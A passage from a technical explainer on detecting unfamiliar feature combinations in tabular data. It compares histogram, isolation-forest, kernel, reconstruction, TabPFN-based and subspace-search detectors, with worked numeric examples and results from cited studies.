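In the first section's band, x and y run from 0 to 1 and always differ by less than 0.1. Five equal bins per feature divide the square into 25 cells. The band touches 13 of them, which together cover 52 percent of the square, although the band itself covers only 19 percent. With 1,000 reference points, the point (0.25, 0.85) falls in an empty cell and gets a smoothed score of 5.3 bits. The point (0.05, 0.35) is also well outside the band, but it shares a cell with about 26 reference points near one corner of that cell, so it scores only 0.5 bits.

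Narrower bins follow the band more closely, but the cells again contain too little data. With 20 bins per feature there are 400 cells, which would hold an average of 2.5 reference points each if the features were independent. The cell containing (0.05, 0.35) is now empty, but so few points were expected there that its smoothed score is only 1.8 bits.

Binning also discards the order of the values, so an empty cell beside a crowded one gets the same score as an empty cell far from all the data if their expected counts are equal. A neighbour distance would distinguish the two. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a bin boundary can get very different scores. A value beyond the reference range usually ends up in the outermost bin, where a height of 246 cm is recorded as "tall", so a range check has to come before binning.

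## How do detectors based on trees, boundaries and prediction work?

Binning two features together can leave many cells with too few reference points to judge whether a combination is unusual. Some of the fastest detectors avoid this by scoring each feature separately, but they lose the information about which values occur together.

### Scoring each feature separately

HBOS, the histogram-based outlier score, divides each feature into bins and measures how common the input's bin is. It then adds up the surprise of the separate values:

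score(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y)

The first section split the surprise of an input into these two terms and a third for the surprise of the combination. HBOS leaves out the third. In the register of dogs, it gives a pregnant male the same score as a pregnant female, because half the dogs are male and half are female. In the earlier example with clusters centred on (0, 5), (10, 5), (5, 0) and (5, 10), it gives the point (5, 5) a score of 3.2 and the centre of each cluster a score of 3.9. It rates the empty middle as more familiar than the cluster centres because 5 is the most common value of both features.

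ECOD and COPOD replace the histogram with tail probabilities, which measure how extreme each value is within its own feature. COPOD is named after copulas, which describe dependence between features, but its score, like ECOD's, adds up one term per feature. Both detectors give (5, 5) about the lowest possible score because 5 is the median of each feature.

Dependency anomalies like those in *ADBench* keep each feature's distribution, so any detector that adds up separate feature scores gives them the same average score as familiar inputs. These detectors are still useful for finding extreme values and can replace a range check.

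### Isolation forests

An isolation forest also examines one feature at a time, but each step depends on the previous ones. To build each of the forest's many trees, the algorithm takes a random sample of the reference data, picks a feature at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It repeats this on each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, which is about 8 for a sample of 256 points.

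A new input follows the cuts down each tree, and the algorithm counts how many it passes. If the input ends in a part that still holds several reference points, the algorithm adds the number of further cuts that a group of that size would typically need. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after a few cuts. The score is

s = 2^(−h / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here h is the input's average depth over all trees, n is the size of the sample, and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The value c(n) is a typical depth, about 10.2 for 256 points. An input with that average depth scores 0.5, and one with an average depth of 4 scores 0.76.

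An isolation forest can detect some unfamiliar combinations through successive cuts on different features. In the first section's band, where x and y always differ by less than 0.1, a cut at x = 0.5 puts the point (0.2, 0.8) among reference points whose y is below 0.6. A further cut at y = 0.3 leaves it with only those whose x is above 0.2. The point is now in an empty corner, and a few more cuts isolate it. However, the forest isolates a genuine point at the end of the band, such as (0, 0), about as quickly. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.68 for an isolation forest and 0.85 for nearest neighbours on artificial dependency anomalies.

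*Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) describes a worse failure, using two clusters centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0). Both features often take the values 0 and 10, but no reference point lies near (0, 0) or (10, 10). If the first cut is at x = 5, the input (0, 0) goes to the same side as the cluster around (0, 10). Every later cut on y falls between that cluster's lowest and highest points, so none can separate (0, 0) from the lowest points. The tree therefore treats (0, 0) the same as a point on the cluster's lower edge with a typical x.

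A map of the forest's scores therefore shows low-scoring patches near (0, 0) and (10, 10), which Hariri and colleagues call "ghost" clusters. The unfamiliar combinations lie in these patches. The point (5, 5) in the four-cluster example is a similar case because it lines up with two clusters on each axis. In another test, the data followed a sine wave, and the forest treated them almost as one solid rectangle, so a point between two crests got a low score.

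### Slanted cuts

The extended isolation forest replaces the vertical and horizontal cuts with cuts in random directions. At each step it draws a direction n, by taking each coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and a point p within the range of the remaining data. An input x goes to the left if

(x − p) · n ≤ 0

and otherwise to the right. A cut along the line x + y = 5 leaves (0, 0) alone in a single step. No vertical or horizontal cut can do this, because it always has reference points on both sides.

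Hariri and colleagues trained both kinds of forest on 2,000 points and added 200 anomalies. With the two clusters, the AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.999. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flags are correct, rose from 0.303 to 0.997. The ghost clusters also disappeared from the map. This is more direct evidence than these scores, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 200 anomalies lay where the ghost clusters had been. With the sine wave, the AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.924. The gains on real data were smaller, from 0.714 to 0.778 on satellite measurements and from 0.859 to 0.862 on mammography data.

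Slanted cuts make the forest sensitive to units. If one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000, almost every slanted cut is in effect a cut on the second feature alone, so the features need rescaling first. Hariri and colleagues also allow cuts that use only some of the features, which they suggest for data whose features have very different ranges, though cuts that used all the features did better in their tests.

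### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the reference data. It measures a new input's similarity to the reference points x₁ to xₙ and flags the input if f is negative:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ) − ρ

The function K, called the kernel, measures similarity. A common choice is

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width σ determines how quickly it falls.

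Training sets the weights α, which add up to 1, and the cutoff ρ. The weights minimize the weighted average similarity between reference points, which shifts weight towards the edges of the data. Points well inside the boundary get a weight of zero, and the others are called support vectors. The setting ν caps each weight at 1/(νn), and at most a share ν of the reference points can fall outside the boundary.

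The kernel uses all the features at once, so this detector can find unfamiliar combinations, but only if σ is suitable. In the four-cluster example, if all of each cluster's weight lies at its centre, σ = 1 gives an average similarity of 0.25 at each centre and 0.000004 at (5, 5), so the detector flags (5, 5). With σ = 10, these values become 0.79 and 0.88. The wide kernel merges the clusters into one region, and the detector treats the empty middle as the most familiar point in it.

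If the kernel is too narrow, the detector recognizes only inputs very close to a reference point as familiar. With 1,000 reference points, a new input in the middle of a cluster is typically about 0.08 from the nearest one. If σ is 0.02, their similarity is only 0.0003, and the detector flags an ordinary input. The setting ν doesn't prevent this, because it limits how many reference points are flagged, not how many new inputs are. Users can detect a kernel that is too narrow by testing it on held-out familiar data, but to detect one that is too wide, they need examples of unfamiliar combinations, which they may have to construct.

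### Reconstruction from principal components

A detector can also find a broken relation by describing each input with fewer numbers than it has features. This description is accurate only if the features keep their usual relations. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the reference data vary most. The detector projects an input onto these directions, converts the result back into the original features, and scores the input by its squared difference from this reconstruction.

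For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, a detector with one component keeps only each input's position along the rising diagonal. It therefore reconstructs (1.5, 1.5) perfectly but reconstructs (1.5, −1.5) as (0, 0). The squared error for the second point is 4.5, which is 45 times the average for familiar inputs.

But the detector also reconstructs (7, 7) perfectly, although both values are far outside the normal range. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that any input that lies exactly in the directions the detector keeps has an error of zero, and that such inputs exist at any distance from the reference data. A range check would catch (7, 7), so the two methods complement each other.

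If the detector keeps as many components as there are features, it reconstructs every input perfectly and can't flag anything. If it keeps too few, ordinary variation produces large errors. In the four-cluster example, it can't flag (5, 5) with any number of components, because that point is the mean of the data, which principal component analysis always reconstructs perfectly.

### Autoencoders

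An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an input into a short list of numbers, called the latent representation, and then rebuild the input from it. With only linear layers, a fully trained autoencoder keeps the same directions as principal component analysis. Non-linear layers let it follow curves, such as the earlier example in which y is close to x². The detector relies on the assumption that a network trained to rebuild familiar inputs will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

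Bouman and Heskes show that this assumption can fail. They trained small autoencoders that compressed two features into one number. When the data formed two separate clusters, the network also reconstructed some points in the empty space between them well. When the data formed a single cluster, it reconstructed some points far outside the data better than many familiar ones. A network built from ReLUs, the most common non-linear units, can behave like a linear one beyond the edge of the data, so the proof for linear networks explains much of this.

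They found similar failures with images of handwritten digits. One autoencoder was trained only on 0s and 1s. Its reconstruction error was 0.022 for an artificial image that mixed features of both digits, but at least 1.61 for every training image. The artificial image is close to an unfamiliar combination, yet the detector would rank it as more familiar than every training image. The researchers produced it by searching for a latent representation with a low error and decoding it, so the experiment doesn't show how often such an input would occur by chance.

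Whether these failures occurred depended on the random starting weights, the choice of digits and the stage of training. An autoencoder that detects all the anomalies in one test may therefore miss others, and testing it on familiar data alone can't reveal this. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for inputs that a trained autoencoder reconstructs well but shouldn't.

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, observed that autoencoders reconstruct some unfamiliar digits better than many familiar ones. They trained each autoencoder on a single digit and tried ten sizes of latent representation. For the digit 2, the AUROC was 0.900 with 4 latent numbers but 0.652 with 798, roughly the number of pixels in the image. With that many latent numbers, a network can nearly copy any input.

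One remedy was to add the Mahalanobis distance between the input's latent representation and the mean of the training data's representations. For the digit 2 with 32 latent numbers, this raised the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.932. It helped in most cases, but for the digit 5 with 2 latent numbers the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The distance can also miss a mixture of two familiar classes that lies close to the mean, such as (5, 5).

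### Predicting each feature from the others

A more direct test of the relations between features is to predict each feature from the rest. The detector trains one model per feature on the reference data and records how large its errors usually are. It then applies the models to a new input and adds up the errors. *XION* (2026), a method for network traffic, measures how badly the input breaks the relations of feature i as

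vᵢ = |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| / σᵢ

where x̂ᵢ is the predicted value and σᵢ is the usual size of the error in harmless traffic. Dividing by σᵢ puts all the features on the same scale, and a feature that nobody could predict, such as an identification number, rarely gets a high score. *XION* raises an alert only if at least two features exceed a threshold, to avoid reacting to isolated fluctuations.

For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, the best prediction of y is 0.9x, with a typical error of 0.44. At (1.5, −1.5) the prediction is 1.35, so the error is 2.85, or 6.5 times the typical size. Predicting x from y gives the same result. The table compares three scores for the points used earlier, with the last column adding up the squares of v for both features:

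| Point | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Squared error with one component | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average familiar input | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 45 | 4.5 | 85 |
| (0.7, −0.7) | 9.8 | 0.98 | 19 |
| (3, 3) | 9.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the prediction errors clearly separate (0.7, −0.7) from (3, 3), so prediction suits the search for unfamiliar combinations. It also needs a range check, because the errors make the rare values of (3, 3) look familiar.

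When several features are closely related, one wrong value can disturb many predictions. If a height of 182 cm is recorded as 128 cm, the detector's prediction for height won't match the recorded value, and its predictions for weight and shoe size will also be off because they rely on the wrong height. So the feature with the largest prediction error isn't necessarily the one with the wrong value.

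A bigger problem arises if the models predict only an average. In the four-cluster example, y is close to either 0 or 10 when x is 5, so the average prediction is 5. The unfamiliar combination (5, 5) then has an error of zero, while the centre of the real cluster at (5, 0) has an error of 5. To avoid this, the detector needs a model that predicts how probable each value of y is.

### TabPFN as a detector

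TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on a large number of synthetic tables. *FoMo-0D* (Shen, Wen and Akoglu, 2024) explains that training this type of network involves repeatedly choosing a random rule for generating data, using it to produce a table, hiding the answers for some rows and having the network predict them from the other rows. After training on enough tables, the network can make predictions for a new table in one pass. The user supplies the table's rows as context, and the network's weights don't change.

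TabPFN normally predicts one target column, but any feature can serve as the target. Prior Labs' *Anomaly detection*, part of the software's documentation, describes a score based on the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, …, x_d) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

TabPFN estimates each factor, and the software adds their logarithms. The result depends somewhat on the order of the features, so the software averages over several random orders (ten by default, according to the TabPFN documentation). TabICL's *Unsupervised learning* describes the same procedure for a similar model.

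This score can detect (5, 5) because it uses whole distributions instead of averages. With exact probabilities, the value x = 5 contributes 1.6 to the surprise, and y = 5 given x = 5 contributes 12.7. The total of 14.3 matches the Gaussian mixture's score, so the detector flags the point. Like any density score, it also rises when a single value is rare. Ding and colleagues adapted TabPFN differently, by predicting every feature in turn and averaging the errors. Their score responds more specifically to broken relations between features.

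*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* suggests using TabPFN's density estimates to find fraud, equipment failures and poor data, and demonstrates them on a table of credit records. *From Data to Program* (2026) notes that these estimates don't integrate to one, as true probability densities must, and finds them too noisy to compare over very short distances. They can still rank inputs, but it's safer to set the threshold from held-out familiar data than to read them as probabilities. The method is also slow because every feature requires its own prediction.

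Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *uLEAD-TabPFN*, first convert the features into new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the original features. They train this conversion so that TabPFN can predict each coordinate of familiar inputs accurately from the others. A second network estimates how large the error should be for each input. The score is the average of

(actual value − predicted value)² / expected squared error

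over all coordinates. Dividing by the expected error allows for relations that are tighter in some parts of the data than in others, as with height and weight in children and adults.

Lu and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time, using datasets with up to 100 features. The full method had an average AUROC of 83 percent. This fell to 81 percent without the estimate of expected error, 78 percent with decision trees in place of TabPFN, and 72 percent when the method predicted the original features instead of the new coordinates. So a strong prediction model isn't enough if the original features make the relations hard to learn. The method uses only TabPFN's average predictions, so it may still have trouble with cases like (5, 5).

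### Detectors pretrained on synthetic anomalies

FoMo-0D outputs the probability that an input is an outlier, without the separate predictions. Shen and colleagues pretrained it on synthetic tables that contained both familiar points and outliers, so it learned to detect outliers directly. For a new table, the user supplies the rows to test, along with familiar rows as context. The detector needs no training on the table and has no settings to tune. It took an average of 7.7 milliseconds per row.

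The familiar points in the synthetic tables came from Gaussian mixtures with up to five clusters and 100 features. To make outliers, Shen and colleagues kept the clusters' centres, multiplied the variance of some features by five, and took points outside the region holding 90 percent of the original distribution. Some of these outliers can lie between clusters, as (5, 5) does. But the features were independent within each cluster, so no outlier in the training tables could break a correlation inside a cluster. Shen and colleagues left dependency anomalies to future work.

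OutFormer, which Ding and colleagues developed from FoMo-0D, addresses this gap. Its synthetic tables come from three kinds of generator, which produce five kinds of outlier:

| Generator | How it makes outliers |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | Increases the variance of some features |
| Causal models, in which some features determine others | Adds a large disturbance to one feature, which then affects others |
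| Causal models | Removes or reverses a causal link |
| Copulas, which set the dependence separately from each feature's distribution | Pushes some features to extreme values |
| Copulas | Inverts some features or swaps their relative positions, so that the usual relations no longer hold |

The last method directly produces unfamiliar combinations, and training on them greatly improves detection of artificial dependency anomalies. Ding and colleagues trained FoMo-0D's network separately on each kind of outlier. The version trained only on Gaussian mixtures had an AUROC of 0.862 on these anomalies, slightly above the nearest-neighbour detector, while the version trained on dependency anomalies reached 0.994. The latter's test cases came from the same generator as its training cases, so 0.994 is close to a best case.

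Simply mixing all the kinds of table in training made the network worse on real data than training on Gaussian mixtures alone. Ding and colleagues solved this by adjusting the mix during training to favor the kinds of table on which the network got some points confidently right and others confidently wrong. The network had less to learn from tables where it got every answer right or every answer wrong.

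To score a new input, OutFormer averages the results from 50 random selections of reference rows and features. This lets it handle large tables, but it could weaken the signal from an unfamiliar pair of values. If each selection contains half the features, only about a quarter of the selections include both features in a given pair.

### When the unfamiliar input is a new customer

A pretrained detector judges an input against the rows in its context, so it may flag a harmless input because it comes from a person or company missing from those rows. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) study this problem in tables whose rows belong to groups, such as sellers, patients or users. For example, when a model sorts a marketplace's listings into product categories, the detector should accept a listing from a new seller in a known category, even though the context has no example of that seller's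 habits together with that category. It should flag a listing from a category that is missing from the context.

Tests usually split rows at random, which hides the difficulty because most sellers in the test also appear in the context. When the researchers drew the familiar test rows in six tables only from new groups, the AUROC of all eight detectors they tried fell by 5 to 16 points. In a table of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar groups, 0.51 for known gestures from new groups, and 0.76 for an unknown gesture. Flagging rows with low confidence would therefore have tended to pick out known gestures from new groups before the unknown gesture.

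The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which nearby context rows vote on the class. An input far from all of them gets few effective votes, so the prediction returns to the overall frequency of each class, whether the input belongs to a new group or a new class. This doesn't explain the results in three of the tables, where rows far from the context received higher confidence.

Their detector, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), learns what an ordinary new group looks like by removing whole groups from the context and scoring their rows against the remaining groups. It does this for TabPFN's confidence and for three distances:

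- the average distance to the ten nearest context rows
- the same distance, using only the directions that best separate the known classes
- the Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's embedding.

CCD expresses each of an input's four scores relative to the scores of the removed groups. A distance that would be large for a familiar seller may be normal for a new one, so CCD no longer treats it as a warning. CCD also repeats the procedure with randomly removed rows. Let S be the chance that a row from a removed group scores higher than a randomly removed row. Each distance gets a weight proportional to 1 − 2|S − 1/2|, so a distance unaffected by new groups (S = 0.5) gets two and a half times the weight of one with S = 0.8.

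The final score combines the weighted distances v with the confidence score u, which is high when the model is unsure:

score = (v + a·u) / (1 + a)

Here a is the share of rows from removed groups that the model still classifies with a confidence above 0.9. If a is 20 percent, confidence makes up a sixth of the total weight, and it can make up at most half.

On 14 tables where every test row came from a new group, CCD had an average AUROC of 81.8 percent, the highest of 17 detectors. It beat a nearest-neighbour detector tuned for new groups by 7.4 points, and it kept its lead when the researchers replaced TabPFN with two similar models. Removing the confidence score lowered its AUROC by 3.3 points, while removing the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance made almost no difference.

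CCD's lead over TabPFN's chain-rule score, which averaged 74.9 percent, is less certain. CCD did better on 10 of the 14 tables, but the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.17). On its worst table, CCD's AUROC was 48.8 percent, no better than guessing. The inputs to flag came from unknown classes, so the tests don't measure how well CCD finds unfamiliar combinations within a known class.

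Other detectors can also benefit from removing whole groups, as CCD does. If a table contains many visits by each patient, some held-out visits will closely resemble the same patient's visits in the reference set. A threshold based on those held-out visits will be too low for new patients, so the detector will flag more new patients than intended. Holding out all of a patient's visits together gives a more realistic threshold.

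## Why do many features hide an unfamiliar combination?

A detector that combines all of an input's features into one score also adds up the ordinary variation in features unrelated to the broken relation. The textbook chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* gives the example of an aircraft that goes through thousands of airframe tests. A few results may point to a fault, but small, harmless deviations in the others can together add more to the overall distance.

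The earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9 shows the size of the effect. The point (1.5, −1.5) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 45, and 99 percent of familiar inputs score below 9.2. Suppose we add normally distributed features that are independent of the pair and of one another, and the input has ordinary values on all of them. Each one adds 1 to the squared distance on average. If the detector knows the true mean and covariance, and its cutoff always flags 1 percent of familiar inputs, we get:

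| Features in total | Expected squared distance | Cutoff | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 9.2 | 100% |
| 50 | 93 | 76 | 97% |
| 100 | 143 | 136 | 68% |
| 200 | 243 | 249 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1,043 | 1,107 | 8% |

With up to 25 features, the broken pair's contribution of 45 exceeds the cutoff by itself. With more features, detection also depends on chance variation in the others. Their average contribution doesn't affect detection, because it raises the score and the cutoff equally. But the pair becomes harder to detect because familiar scores spread out as features are added. Their standard deviation is √(2d) for d features, so it grows from 2 with two features to 20 with 200, while the pair still contributes 45. A milder break becomes hard to detect with fewer features. For example, the point (0.7, −0.7) scores 9.8, which just exceeds the cutoff with two features, but with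 50 the detector flags it only about 4 percent of the time.

The added features can also be related to one another. If the 200 features form 100 pairs, each with a correlation of 0.9, and the input doesn't fit the correlation in one pair, the expected squared distance is again 243. Every relation that the input fits adds noise to the score.

The AUROC understates this loss. With 200 features it is still about 0.94, but the detector's recall is only 36 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, warn that scores may still rank inputs reasonably well when the scores are too similar to choose a good threshold.

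### When distances grow alike

Nearest-neighbour detectors that use ordinary distance do worse because that distance doesn't account for the correlation. With one correlated pair and 198 irrelevant features, the squared distance between two familiar points averages 400. If an input has typical values on the irrelevant features, its squared distance from the reference points averages 402.5 whether its values on the pair are (1.5, 1.5), which fits the correlation, or (1.5, −1.5), which doesn't.

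The distances also become more alike. With two independent features and 1,000 reference points, the farthest point is typically dozens of times as far from an input as the nearest one. With 200 features, it is only about a third farther away. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version of this. If the variance of

distance / average distance

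approaches 0 as the number of features grows, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. Independent features with the same distribution meet this condition, because the average squared distance grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation grows only with √d. In simulations, the difference between near and far points could blur with as few as 15 features.

Dependence between features can prevent distances from converging. If every feature is a copy of the first, all the data lie on a line, and adding more copies doesn't change the relative distances. Weaker dependence may not be enough. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which each feature is half the previous one plus a new random part, and the distances still converge. *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024) cites a similar 2007 observation that distances converge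 only if the features are weakly dependent or the data have a high intrinsic dimension, meaning that describing them takes many separate quantities.

Similar distances and irrelevant features are often confused, but Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) point out in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that either problem can occur without the other. They generated clusters with up to 640 features and found that, as features were added, the nearest distance grew much faster than the gap between nearest and farthest, even when every feature helped to define the clusters. But clusters with widely separated centres can become easier to tell apart as relevant features are added, so similar distances don't prove that a detector will fail.

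Extra features help if they provide more evidence that the input breaks a correlation. Suppose ten features all have correlations of 0.9 with one another, and an input has the value 1.5 on nine of them and −1.5 on the tenth. Its squared distance is 83. If eight of the ten features were irrelevant, the expected squared distance would be only 53.

*The Curse Revisited* (2021) studies how fast this evidence has to grow. Noise becomes unlikely to change which points are neighbours if the differences between the true distances grow slightly faster than the fourth root of the number of features. For squared distances, the corresponding rate is the square root, and the Mahalanobis example follows the same pattern. The detector catches one broken pair among 50 features 97 percent of the time. With 200 features, four times as many, the input has to break two pairs for the detector to do as well. If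 the input breaks only one pair, the noise eventually hides it as the number of features grows.

### Searching for the features that matter

A detector that examined only the broken pair would compare 45 with 9.2 again. Subspace search tries to find such small sets of features, called subspaces. HiCS, the method of Keller and colleagues, looks for sets whose features depend strongly on one another, since an unfamiliar combination requires dependence. It works as follows:

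1. Take a candidate set, such as x and y, and choose one of its features at random as the test feature.
2. For each other feature in the set, choose a random block of neighbouring values. Keep only the records that fall in all the blocks. These records form a slice.
3. Compare the test feature's distribution in the slice with its marginal distribution in the whole dataset.
4. Repeat this 50 times and average the differences. The average is the set's contrast.
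5. Start with all pairs, keep those with the highest contrast (up to 400 candidates in the main experiments), and combine them into triples. Continue with larger sets until there is nothing left to combine.
6. Drop any set if adding one feature gives a set with higher contrast. Run LOF in each of the best 100 sets and average the scores.

With a correlation of 0.9, the records in the top third of y values have an average x of about 1 instead of 0. Their average for an irrelevant feature stays close to 0.

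HiCS uses wider blocks for larger sets of features so that each slice keeps enough records. With a target share of 10 percent, each block holds 32 percent of the records for a pair of features and 63 percent for a set of five. HiCS therefore compares only one-dimensional distributions and avoids the nearly empty cells that a grid would produce.

Keller and colleagues offer two ways to measure the difference in step 3. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and Welch's t-test, their default, compares the means. Both did well in their experiments, but Welch's test can miss a dependence that leaves the mean unchanged. In the earlier four-cluster example, the mean of y is 5 whatever the value of x, so HiCS with Welch's test would rank this pair no higher than two independent features and could miss the unfamiliar combination (5, 5). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov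 test can detect the dependence, because when x is near 5, y is near 0 or 10.

### How well the search works

Keller and colleagues first tested HiCS on artificial data with 10 to 100 features. They placed clusters in sets of two to five features, then moved five records in each set away from the clusters without making those records stand out on fewer features. LOF run on all the features got worse as the number of features grew, while HiCS kept a high AUROC. HiCS also found most of the five-feature sets, while Enclus, an older search method, found mainly pairs and some triples.

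The improvement was smaller on eight real datasets, where the outliers were members of a rare class. The table gives the AUROC for four of them and the average for all eight:

| Data | LOF on all features | LOF on random sets | LOF with HiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 0.862 | 0.933 | 0.951 |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.942 |
| Ionosphere | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.823 |
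| Arrhythmia | 0.629 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
| Average of all eight | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.801 |

Enclus averaged 0.797, so most of the gain doesn't depend on HiCS's measure of contrast. These tests don't show how many of the rare cases were unfamiliar combinations. On a dataset of handwritten digits, HiCS took 20 minutes in total, compared with 34 seconds for LOF on all the features.

A later comparison was less favourable. In *Flexible and Adaptive Subspace Search for Outlier Analysis*, Keller, Müller and colleagues scored every record of three datasets in every set of up to four or five features. A breast cancer dataset with 31 features had 206,367 such sets. With LOF, 95 of its 198 records had their highest score in a set of three to five features, so a search restricted to pairs would miss the highest score for nearly half the records. Some of those high scores may be due to chance, though, because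 there are far more large sets than pairs.

They treated the records with the highest scores in this exhaustive search as the true outliers. LOF with HiCS had an AUROC of about 0.90 on each dataset, lower than LOF on all the features (0.92 to 0.97) and LOF on random sets (0.95 to 0.97). This is possibly because the comparison used the highest score from any set, whereas the original HiCS experiments used the average because the highest score had worked badly.

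Cribeiro-Ramallo, Matteucci and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Subspace Generation for Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, compared several search methods on 42 real datasets and found that the methods sometimes failed to beat simple baselines. Their own method, V-GAN, trains a neural network to propose a different set of features each time, with all the other features set to zero. The goal is to keep the overall distribution of the data unchanged.

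A statistical test supported this assumption for 21 of the datasets. On those datasets, V-GAN ranked significantly better than using all the features or random sets of features, with each of five detectors. On the others, it did no worse. It was also more than four times as fast as HiCS in a test with up to 10,000 features. The rankings again measure general outlier detection, and two of the five detectors, ECOD and COPOD, can't detect unfamiliar combinations in any set of features.

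### What the search can miss

A large table has too many sets of features to check them all. Two hundred features form 19,900 pairs, about 1.3 million triples and about 2.5 billion sets of five. Skipping most of these sets safely is also hard, because two values can form an unusual pair even when each is common on its own. *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* gives the example of a 20-year-old with severe Alzheimer's disease.

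HiCS would examine that pair because it starts with all pairs. It has more trouble with the earlier case of three features that look independent in every pair but not all together. If no pair shows contrast, each has about a 2 percent chance of being among the 400 that HiCS keeps out of 19,900. HiCS can build the triple only if it keeps at least two of the three pairs, which would happen in roughly one search in 800. With 28 features or fewer, there are at most 378 pairs, so HiCS keeps them all under a limit of 400 and can reach the triple.

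Like mutual information, contrast is an average over the data, so it can be low for a strict rule that applies to few records. In the dog register, the share of pregnant dogs in a slice of males is only 3 percentage points below the share in the whole register, and many harmless relations would rank higher.

### Removing or combining features

A simpler option is to remove irrelevant features before running the detector. If a feature is independent of all the others taken together, it can't take part in an unfamiliar combination, and a range check can cover its extreme values. In the example with 198 irrelevant features, removing them solves the problem. Removing features doesn't help when the table contains 100 correlated pairs and an input might violate the correlation in any one of them. Different tests may also matter for different faults in the aircraft, so no single selection of tests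 suits every input.

Principal component analysis can hide an unfamiliar combination if the user keeps only the directions with the most variance. In the correlated pair, the rising diagonal has a variance of 1.9 and the falling one 0.1, while each irrelevant feature has a variance of 1. Keeping the top 100 of 200 components discards the falling diagonal, the only direction in which (1.5, −1.5) is unusual. On Keller and colleagues' artificial data, LOF had an AUROC close to 0.5 after such a reduction.

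The smallest component alone would give the point a squared distance of 45, above the cutoff of 6.6. So for tight linear relations, examining the directions with little variance makes sense, provided there are enough reference data to estimate those directions.

Feature bagging runs a detector on many random sets of features and combines the scores. It doesn't need to search for the right features, but each set must be large enough to have a good chance of including them. With 100 features, a random set of 25 has a 6 percent chance of containing a given pair and a 0.07 percent chance of containing a given group of five. It takes about 48 such sets to have a 95 percent chance of including the pair at least once, and about 4,200 for the group of five. Sets of 75 features raise the chances per set to 56 and 23 percent, but they also include most of the irrelevant features.

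RefOut, the method proposed in *Flexible and Adaptive Subspace Search for Outlier Analysis*, starts with random sets. For each suspicious record, it searches for features that raise the record's score when they appear together in a set, then scores the record again with fewer features. With LOF, it reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 on the three datasets described above, slightly better than random sets. According to *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection*, none of these methods solves the case of tables with thousands of features, where many are weakly relevant and even more are irrelevant.

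### False alarms from many tests

Testing many sets of features also creates false alarms. If a detector tests all 19,900 pairs and each test flags 1 percent of familiar inputs, a familiar input gets an average of 199 flags. Zimek and colleagues make the same point with single features. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, only about 7 percent of familiar inputs stay within three standard deviations of the mean on all of them.

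A standard correction divides the allowed false positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at or below 1 percent, the cutoffs for the 200-feature example have to rise as follows:

| Sets tested | Number of tests | Cutoff | Expected score of the best set with the broken pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right pair, known in advance | 1 | 9.2 | 45 |
| 100 pairs chosen in advance | 100 | 18 | 45 |
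| All pairs | 19,900 | 29 | 45 |
| All triples | 1.3 million | 41 | 54 |
| All sets of five | 2.5 billion | 62 | 67 |

Even a search of all pairs easily detects (1.5, −1.5), which the Mahalanobis distance on all 200 features usually misses. A search of all sets of five detects it most of the time, but by a much smaller margin. The highest-scoring set adds the three most extreme other features to the broken pair, which raises the score by about 22, but the extra tests raise the cutoff by 33. The milder break at (0.7, −0.7) scores 9.8, which would fall below the cutoff even in a search of only 100 pairs, so finding it requires a very short list of candidates.

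Zimek and colleagues recommend choosing a few candidate sets without looking at the input to be tested. A novelty detector can do this by running the search on the reference data alone. The user can then compute the highest score over the chosen sets for each of several held-out familiar inputs, and set the threshold from those scores. This threshold accounts for the number of tests and the overlap between sets.

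Averaging the scores, as HiCS does, also reduces false alarms, but it again dilutes the signal from an unfamiliar combination. If an input has an LOF of 5 in one set and 1 in the other 99, its average is only 1.04.

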